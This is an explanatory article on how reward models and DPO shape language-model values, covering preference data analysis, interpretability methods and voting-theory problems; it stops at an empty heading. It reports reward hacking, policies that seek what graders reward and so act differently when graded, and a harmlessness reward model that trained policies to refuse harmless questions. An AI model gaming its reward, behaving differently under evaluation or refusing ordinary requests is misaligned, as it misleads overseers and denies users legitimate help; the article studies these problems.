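# Interpretable Reward Models and the Values They Teach Language Models

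## How reward models learn preferences and why their scores are hard to read

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that predicts how much people would prefer that response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, which makes it fluent and well informed but does little to make it helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score highly.

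A reward model gives a score without reasons. The score may rise with accuracy, but it may also rise with length, flattery or heavy use of bullet points, and training will encourage whatever raises it. Some researchers therefore try to find out what drives the scores of existing reward models, while others build new models whose scores split into readable parts. This work is fairly recent. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that few reward models were open to study until RewardBench, a public benchmark and leaderboard, spurred activity among academic and open-source groups.

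### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it far easier to choose between two things than to give each a calibrated score. The labels don't purely reflect the crowdworkers' own opinions, since crowdworkers usually apply the developer's guidelines.

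Most reward models get from labels to scores by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.0, the gap of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73 that people prefer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

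The network itself usually starts as a copy of a language model, the base model. Engineers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a small layer that turns the network's final internal state into the score. They then train on the pairs with the loss

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the response scoring 2.0, and about 1.31 if the annotator chose the other one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin barely change the weights, while pairs in the wrong order change them strongly.

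The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no fixed meaning. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that any amount that depends only on the prompt can be added to the reward without changing the preferences it implies. If an answer about taxes scores 5 and a poem scores 2, the scores therefore don't show which is the better piece of work.

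The formula also assumes that a single scale of quality exists. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. If each pair appears equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the annotators had a clear preference in each. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, in general, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data. The learned scores therefore depend on which comparisons were collected as well as on what people prefer.

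A reward model's scores have a simple interpretation when the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. The ideal score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Any feature more common among winners than losers therefore raises the score, whether or not it was the reason they won.

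### From scores to a trained model

The language model in training goes by the name of policy. It starts from a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage, and the usual training goal is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the prompt, y a response, π the policy and π₀ the reference policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the average, over responses that the policy writes, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a price at all. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

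This goal has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under the reference policy and rewards of 0 and 2. If β = 1, the first weight stays at 0.8 and the second becomes 0.2 × e², or about 1.48. Dividing both by their sum, 2.28, gives new probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. Halving β to 0.5 would move them to about 0.07 and 0.93. Real training only approximates this optimum, because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute Z(x).

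It also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the example, log(0.35/0.8) is about −0.82 and log(0.65/0.2) is about 1.18. The difference is 2, the same as the gap between the original rewards. The leftover term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect any preference. The expression β log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward, and it can be computed using only the probabilities that two language models assign.

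Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss where the score used to be. The Z terms cancel and leave

loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the implicit rewards differ by log 4, and the predicted preference is 0.8. DPO lets developers train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than RLHF at controlling the sentiment of texts and matched or beat RLHF in summarisation and dialogue. DPO matters for interpretability because the trained model still contains a reward function, which anyone with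 access to the response probabilities from before and after training can compute.

The meaning of β varies between papers, so readers who compare them need to check it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the optimum with exp(β·r) and puts 1/β in front of the KL term, so a larger β allows a larger change from the reference model, whereas in the DPO paper it allows a smaller one. Its formula for the implicit reward puts β in front of the log ratio, as in DPO, but the factor that follows from its own optimum is 1/β. This slip changes the scale of the implicit rewards but not their ranking.

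### Over-optimisation

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose choices it learned from. A policy can exploit the imperfections to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is usually called reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a way to measure this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

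The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n sampling and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the sizes of the proxy and its data. The best-of-n curve, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, also predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL divergence and acted much like stopping early, though this result might depend on the experiment's settings.

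Random error in the proxy could explain part of the shortfall, since picking the highest score partly means picking errors that happen to raise the score. But in the simplest version of this explanation, where the errors are well-behaved and independent of quality, the gold score would grow more slowly than the proxy score and never fall. The downturn means that the errors didn't meet those conditions or that some other mechanism was at work. The curves don't show which features of the responses were responsible.

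Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

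A recent follow-up, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), adds the amount of data to the law. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The law fitted closely in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The returns to data are small, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the ceiling it sets by only about 40 per cent.

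### Learned reward models in 2026

Post-training, the stage after initial learning from text, now uses several kinds of reward. Developers use a verifiable reward where an automatic check exists, such as a unit test for code or a known answer in mathematics. Elsewhere, they often ask a judge model, itself a language model, to grade responses, sometimes against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that checking correctness does not determine what else to reward or by how much, and that rubrics make training depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

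The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved furthest from the classical recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has replaced scalar reward models with a generative one, which evaluates responses in text using rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. This method still needs a small, varied set of human annotations.

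Other developers combine several kinds of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes using rule-based rewards, outcome reward models and generative reward models together. Rules are precise and readable but cover only what a rule can express. Outcome reward models give steady signals efficiently but are the easiest to hack through superficial patterns. Generative reward models resist such hacking better, but their grades are noisier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a model from another Chinese company, StepFun, describes a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. This reward model was trained on preference pairs with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry loss, so pairs and score differences are still used in systems that no longer look like a network with a reward head.

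### One number, many reasons

Suppose someone asks whether two common medicines are safe together. Response A is short and gives the correct warning. Response B is long and friendly and mentions the danger only vaguely. An imaginary reward model might arrive at its scores like this:

| What contributes to the score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Length | +0.1 | +1.1 |
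| Friendly tone | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Score | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Anyone who sees only the last row has to treat the responses as equally good, and so does the training algorithm. The policy can then raise its score by adding either facts or words, and words are easier to add. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. If developers could see that a high score came 40 per cent from helpfulness and 60 per cent from length, they would recognise the bias and could correct it.

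An ordinary reward model computes a score by multiplying the thousands of numbers in its final internal state by learned weights and adding up the results. Nothing indicates what each number represents. The training data also don't determine which qualities the model learns to reward. If the correct answers in the preference pairs also tended to be longer, a network that rewards correctness and one that rewards length can rank most of the pairs identically and disagree only on new responses. Preference labels also omit how much better one response is than the other. Wang and colleagues describe datasets in which people or models first rated each response from 1 to 5, and the curators then kept only which response was preferred. A pair rated 1 and 5 therefore gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

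*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, lists poor interpretability among the limitations of scalar rewards and finds written critiques easier to interpret. But a readable critique can still give the wrong reason for a score. For example, it may praise a response for accuracy when its length determined the score. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation identifies what drives the score.

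### Sparse autoencoders

One tool for getting from unlabelled numbers to nameable properties is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one. It has two parts. The encoder takes an internal state h, say 4,096 numbers, and computes a much longer list z, say 65,000 numbers, each of them zero or positive:

z = max(0, W·h + b).

The decoder tries to rebuild the original state from that list:

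ĥ = D·z + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make ĥ close to h while keeping nearly all entries of z at zero. A common loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σzᵢ, where a larger λ leaves fewer entries active. Some versions instead keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero. This sparsity can make the entries readable, because if only 50 out of 65,000 are active for a given response, each has to stand for something fairly specific. Researchers call each entry a feature and name it by looking for what the texts that activate it most have in common.

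If the reward head is linear, a sparse autoencoder on the final internal state can also be used to split the score by feature. The head computes w·h with weights w, so the score is approximately a constant plus the sum of zᵢ(w·dᵢ), where dᵢ is the column of D for feature i. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, much like a row in the table above. The sum omits the effect of anything in h that the decoder fails to reconstruct, and each feature's name is still someone's interpretation of its examples.

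### Three meanings of "learned values"

The "values" a system has learned can refer to preferences in the data, the reward model or the policy. Preferences in the data are regularities in what annotators chose. The reward model's preferences are whatever systematically raises or lowers its scores, and the policy's preferences show in the answers it gives. DPO produces no separate reward model, but researchers can examine its implicit reward instead.

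A reward model's scores can differ from the preferences in its training data. Christian and colleagues found in 2025 that ten open reward models with similar training objectives scored the same one-word answers substantially differently. Those models came from several developers, so differences in data could explain part of the variation. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues held the preference data and training procedure fixed and still found differences in values that came from the base model.

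*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model that was meant to encourage harmlessness but rewarded policies for refusing harmless questions. The experiments used separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that Anthropic published. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies learned to refuse questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training scored these refusals positively, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, scored them negatively.

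A policy's behaviour can also differ from what its reward model favours. In the worked example above, the optimal policy still gives the lower-reward answer 35 per cent of the time because the reference policy favoured it so strongly. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy will never produce it, however high its reward. Training may also teach a policy to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, a tendency known as reward-seeking. The policy's answers under grading are then a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

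## What the preference data teaches

Two responses usually differ in many ways at once, and a preference label doesn't record which difference decided the choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes or a liberal arts education, and nobody would guess that alphabetical order decided it. A Bradley-Terry model lacks the background knowledge people use to make that guess, so it treats all the differences as equally plausible reasons.

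Patterns across thousands of choices can narrow down what the preference data teaches, although a single choice can't establish it. Researchers can look for these patterns before anyone trains a reward model.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, WIMHF, that finds these patterns without a predefined list of candidates. The paper calls a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, so that the labels could show whether people like it, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response the annotators chose.

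If many pairs in a dataset contrast secular advice with traditional advice, the labels can show which kind annotators prefer. They show a preference for secular advice if annotators choose it more often. If both responses in every pair are secular, the labels contain no information about this preference, however strongly the annotators hold it.

What a dataset can measure therefore depends on how its creators generated the responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM sampled responses from 21 language models, and those responses differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. Developers can analyze how responses differ before they pay for any labels.

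### From response pairs to named features

WIMHF starts with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar lists. An OpenAI embedding model turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and the method subtracts one list from the other:

d = e(A) − e(B).

A sparse autoencoder then represents each difference d using 32 features, about four of which are active for an average pair. Its inputs are embeddings of the responses, not the internal states of a reward model, so it describes only the data. Features can also take negative values. For a feature that represents emoji use, a positive value means that response A uses more emojis, and a negative value means that response B does. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset.

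Next, a language model, GPT-5, names each feature by reading five pairs with very high values of the feature and describing what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits each description better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The method keeps the description with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

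On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, only 4.9 of 32 passed. But the mean fidelity of the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so a short description often captures only part of what activates a feature.

The last step is a logistic regression for each feature:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β·z + γ·ℓ).

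Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Both z and ℓ are measured in standard deviations. Many features correlate with length. Headings, for example, appear mostly in long responses, so without the length term β would partly measure a preference for long responses. A β of −0.37 means one more unit of the feature multiplies the odds of winning by about 0.69, which turns an even chance into about 41 per cent. Movva and colleagues also convert β into an average change in win rate at equal length, which is easier to interpret.

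### What annotators reward in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Besides PRISM, Community Alignment and HH-RLHF, they used upvotes on Reddit comments, the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference mixture for the open model Tulu 3, and votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where visitors compare chatbots. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

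To check how much the short list of features captures, the researchers used it to predict the labels and compared the result with a reward model fine-tuned from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. On the five datasets with separate published figures, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. That share ranged from 93 per cent on LMArena, where the features predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, to 30 per cent on HH-RLHF, where they miss most of what a reward model can learn.

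Another check used explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. A language model judged whether any of the four active features for a pair matched the explanation. It found a match for 60.4 per cent of 5,000 explanations, compared with 33.3 per cent for four random inactive features. But the judge was told to ignore direction, so an explanation praising a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result shows that the features often concern what annotators noticed, but it doesn't test whether the method correctly distinguishes their likes from their dislikes.

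The table gives some of the expressed preferences. Each figure is the change in win rate, in percentage points, when a response has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
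| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

LMArena voters' dislike of refusals is the most worrying of these. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. HH-RLHF annotators had the opposite preference, so training a reward model on both datasets gives it contradictory signals about safety.

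Movva and colleagues compared the datasets directly by having a language model look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured responses that took a critical stance and emphasised harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in ways nobody planned.

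### Why the features can mislead

The figure for sustainability in Community Alignment probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant answers rather than indifference to the environment. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the planet's sake. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The annotators are unlikely to have cared little about the environment, since 75 per cent of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

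WIMHF can't distinguish these explanations by itself because it embeds only the responses, not the prompts. A reward model also reads the prompt, so it could learn to penalize mentions of sustainability only when nobody asked about it, or everywhere. If the examples are typical, the data contain too few prompts about sustainability to rule out the broader lesson. Adding prompts to the embeddings made little difference to prediction on average, but on HH-RLHF a version that modelled how prompt and response interact raised the AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

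The regressions also show correlation, not causation, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. The correlations are still useful for predicting what a reward model might learn, because it can pick up a feature that never influenced the annotators. They are much weaker evidence of what people value.

Researchers also choose how many features the autoencoder learns, so a preference missing from the list may still be in the data. With 128 features instead of 32, the autoencoder for Community Alignment learned 72 distinct features instead of 24, though a larger share were redundant and predictions did not improve across the datasets.

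### Relabelling and personalisation

Movva and colleagues tested whether they could use the refusal feature to repair the LMArena data. They took the pairs with the largest values of the feature, swapped the chosen and rejected responses, and trained a reward model on the result. They tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public benchmark, where guessing gives 25 per cent. A reward model trained on the unchanged data scored 8.9 per cent, far worse than guessing, so it had learned to favour unsafe responses. A model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2 per cent. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

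This is stronger evidence than a regression because the researchers changed the data and observed the effect. A fairly small number of labels had a large influence on what the reward model learned about safety, and the researchers used the feature to find them. But swapping a label both removes a bad example and adds a good one, so the test doesn't show how much each change contributed. The test also measured the reward model's judgements, not the behaviour of a policy trained with it.

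The same labels affect public rankings of chatbots. LMArena turns votes into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess. After the 1,000 swaps, the scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A single set of labels also hides how some preferences vary between people. Movva and colleagues estimated a separate β for each Community Alignment annotator who had rated enough conversations. Annotators differed most over whether they preferred prose or lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred prose.

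They then personalised only this feature's coefficient in a preference model, keeping the others the same for everyone. With 16 conversations per annotator, the AUC on new conversations rose by up to 1.1 per cent. Choosing conversations in which the two styles differed sharply made learning faster. The gain is small, and a black-box method might achieve more, but a developer can use this approach to adapt the format to each user without adapting political content. Community Alignment was the only dataset with enough ratings per person for the test.

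### Preferences written as principles

An older method produces written rules instead of numerical features. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a set of principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with the choices in a dataset and looks for a short constitution that would lead a language model to make the same choices. It treats the task as compression, using a few sentences to represent hundreds or thousands of labels.

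Their algorithm first prompts a language model with individual labeled pairs to generate principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the pairs and votes for the first response, the second, or neither. The algorithm discards principles that rarely apply or don't help reproduce the labels, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

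Testing the result on ordinary preferences is difficult because language models already agree with most of them and may reproduce the labels without help from the constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements, and derived constitutions from 65 of the reversed pairs. On 65 new pairs, GPT-4o agreed with about 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the principles helped only a model that could follow them.

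The method also finds biases. Choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched about 57 per cent of the relevant labels on LMArena and 58 per cent on PRISM. Choosing neutrality over information matched 58 per cent on PRISM but only 41 per cent on LMArena, which is consistent with WIMHF's findings on both datasets. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles don't reveal the annotators' reasoning, and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well.

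Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking ten features or principles from each method per dataset. After controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 principles. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena preference for unsafe responses, but it did at least as well as WIMHF on PKU-SafeRLHF, and its broader principles added information that WIMHF's narrower features lacked. A related toolkit, *Feedback Forensics* (2025), measures which personality traits a feedback dataset encourages.

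Written principles are easy to read, but a list of them is not enough to choose between answers when the principles conflict. If a constitution contains both "prefer concise answers" and "prefer detailed answers", something outside the list has to determine which takes priority when a short answer is compared with a thorough one. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared a language model that read the whole constitution with a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs of answers. The language model reproduced 64.5 per cent of the human labels, against 60.7 per cent for the vote, but part of its advantage may have come from its own preferences rather than the constitution.

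Language models also differ in how they interpret the same principle. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the same model on repeated runs. Rewriting weak principles using counterexamples raised the agreement between the language model and the majority vote to 78 per cent and nearly closed the gap in accuracy, but it did little to improve agreement between models.

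Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct a model's description of their preferences. A language model lists reasons for choosing either option, condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and scores options on each. The method finds a direction in the embeddings for every dimension. After each choice, people see what the model has inferred about them and can edit it. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and people's edits could improve them further. The dimensions captured 14 to 17 per cent of the variation between options for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6 per cent for chatbot responses, so the approach may work less well on the data that reward models use.

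### One score from people who disagree

When annotators disagree, the training method has to combine their preferences into one score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses this as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity and, in HH-RLHF, whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

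Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. When one response's score rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between that response's average predicted and actual win rates. At the best fit, this difference must be zero for every response. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of responses, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their actual win rates.

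Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B > C > A. Everyone follows their own ranking without error.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people prefer A to B, and most people prefer A to C, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. If C's score is 0, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model therefore predicts that 42 per cent of people prefer A to B, when 60 per cent do. Training can magnify this error. If the reference policy gives all three responses the same probability and the KL penalty is weak, with β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses B more than 95 per cent of the time.

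In voting theory, a candidate that beats every other candidate by majority is a Condorcet winner, and many people think a fair rule should choose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to choose the Condorcet winner among the problems that reward models inherit from Borda count. One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, with the drawback that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

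The outcome also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. Nobody ranks C first, yet without it A would win with 60 per cent. Near-copies can also change the result. If the dataset contains four paraphrases of A and annotators are evenly split between them, each paraphrase wins 54 per cent of its comparisons on average and B wins only 52 per cent, so A moves ahead although nobody has changed their mind. This is a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

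Developers sometimes reduce several annotators' votes on a pair to one majority label before training. In the example, A would then win both of its comparisons and come first. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. This preprocessing step can therefore change which response the reward model favours.

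Annotators can exploit the rule too. If the 60 per cent group falsely reported A > C > B, B's average would fall from 70 to 40 per cent and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Real reward models also have to use one set of weights for all responses, and the weights that best fit the rest of the data may put a given pair in the wrong order. For a model with a linear reward head on fixed features, Halpern and colleagues report a proof that training can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a suitable reweighting of the loss can prevent this.

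### Strong preferences and hidden disagreement

Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from this information and 20 per cent gain 10 points. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the information wins only 20 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to penalise it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

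Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that hidden context may matter. They tested this on HH-RLHF by measuring how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. With one version of the method, the share was 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The lower combined share revealed the conflict, even though the reward model had no information about which labels belonged to which goal.

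This matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25 per cent of the jailbreak prompts, against 4 per cent for one trained only on harmlessness data. Another version of the new method initially preferred the harmful answer for 32 per cent. This fell to 13 per cent when the researchers scored each response by the bottom end of its range, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A response that is very helpful by one standard and very harmful by the other has a low bottom end, so this scoring ranks it lower.

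Better data collection could also help. If a population splits evenly between two responses, a single comparison per person can't show whether everyone is indifferent or two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify different types of annotator, under certain assumptions about their preferences.

Some labels may not reflect a stable preference, but in a dataset of comparisons they look the same as labels that do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) separates unstable preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give without having a real opinion. For example, when a chatbot replies to "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you?", the researchers could not think of any preference that would lead someone to rate the exchange higher or lower. They thought genuine preferences were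 much more plausible on questions such as how a chatbot should discuss a controversial public figure.

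## What reward models rank highest and what they inherit from their base models

Two reward models trained on the same preference pairs can rank answers differently, partly because their base models had already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. Researchers can't learn what a reward model inherited from its base model by studying the preference data, so they have to examine the reward model's scores. One way is to score every possible short answer, so that the result doesn't depend on which examples they choose.

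### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues introduced this method, exhaustive token search, in 2025. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, often a word or part of one. The method pairs a question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with every token in the reward model's vocabulary and sorts the tokens by score. This is feasible for single-token answers because reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 have vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000. Testing every two-token answer on a Gemma-based model would require about 65 billion scores.

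The method was applied to ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. Four used Gemma 2 as their base model, and six used a version of Llama 3.

Two small reward models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The one based on Llama put "freedom" first and also ranked "imagination" and "opportunity" highly. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model's lowest-ranked items were mostly fragments of computer code, such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues first saw signs of harmlessness training in one list and of helpfulness training in the other. But they report in their 2026 study that both models were trained on the same preference data, so different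 training goals probably don't explain the difference.

Scores can't be compared directly between models, since one model's average was about −30 and another's about 17. Christian and colleagues therefore compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a τ of 1 and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. On a list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, the average τ between two reward models was 0.55, so on average two models put about 78 per cent of pairs in the same order. "Unconditional love" came first in five of the ten models' rankings, "Sports bra" in one and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" in another.

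The 2025 study suggested that base models caused some of this disagreement, but its evidence was weak. Models with the same base ranked tokens more similarly, and sharing a base alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in similarity. But when the analysis also included each model's position on RewardBench, sharing a base mattered little, with a coefficient of 0.05 against 0.69 for RewardBench position. The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models all used Gemma. Separating them requires training models on different bases with everything else held fixed, which the same group did a year later.

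### Framing and word frequency

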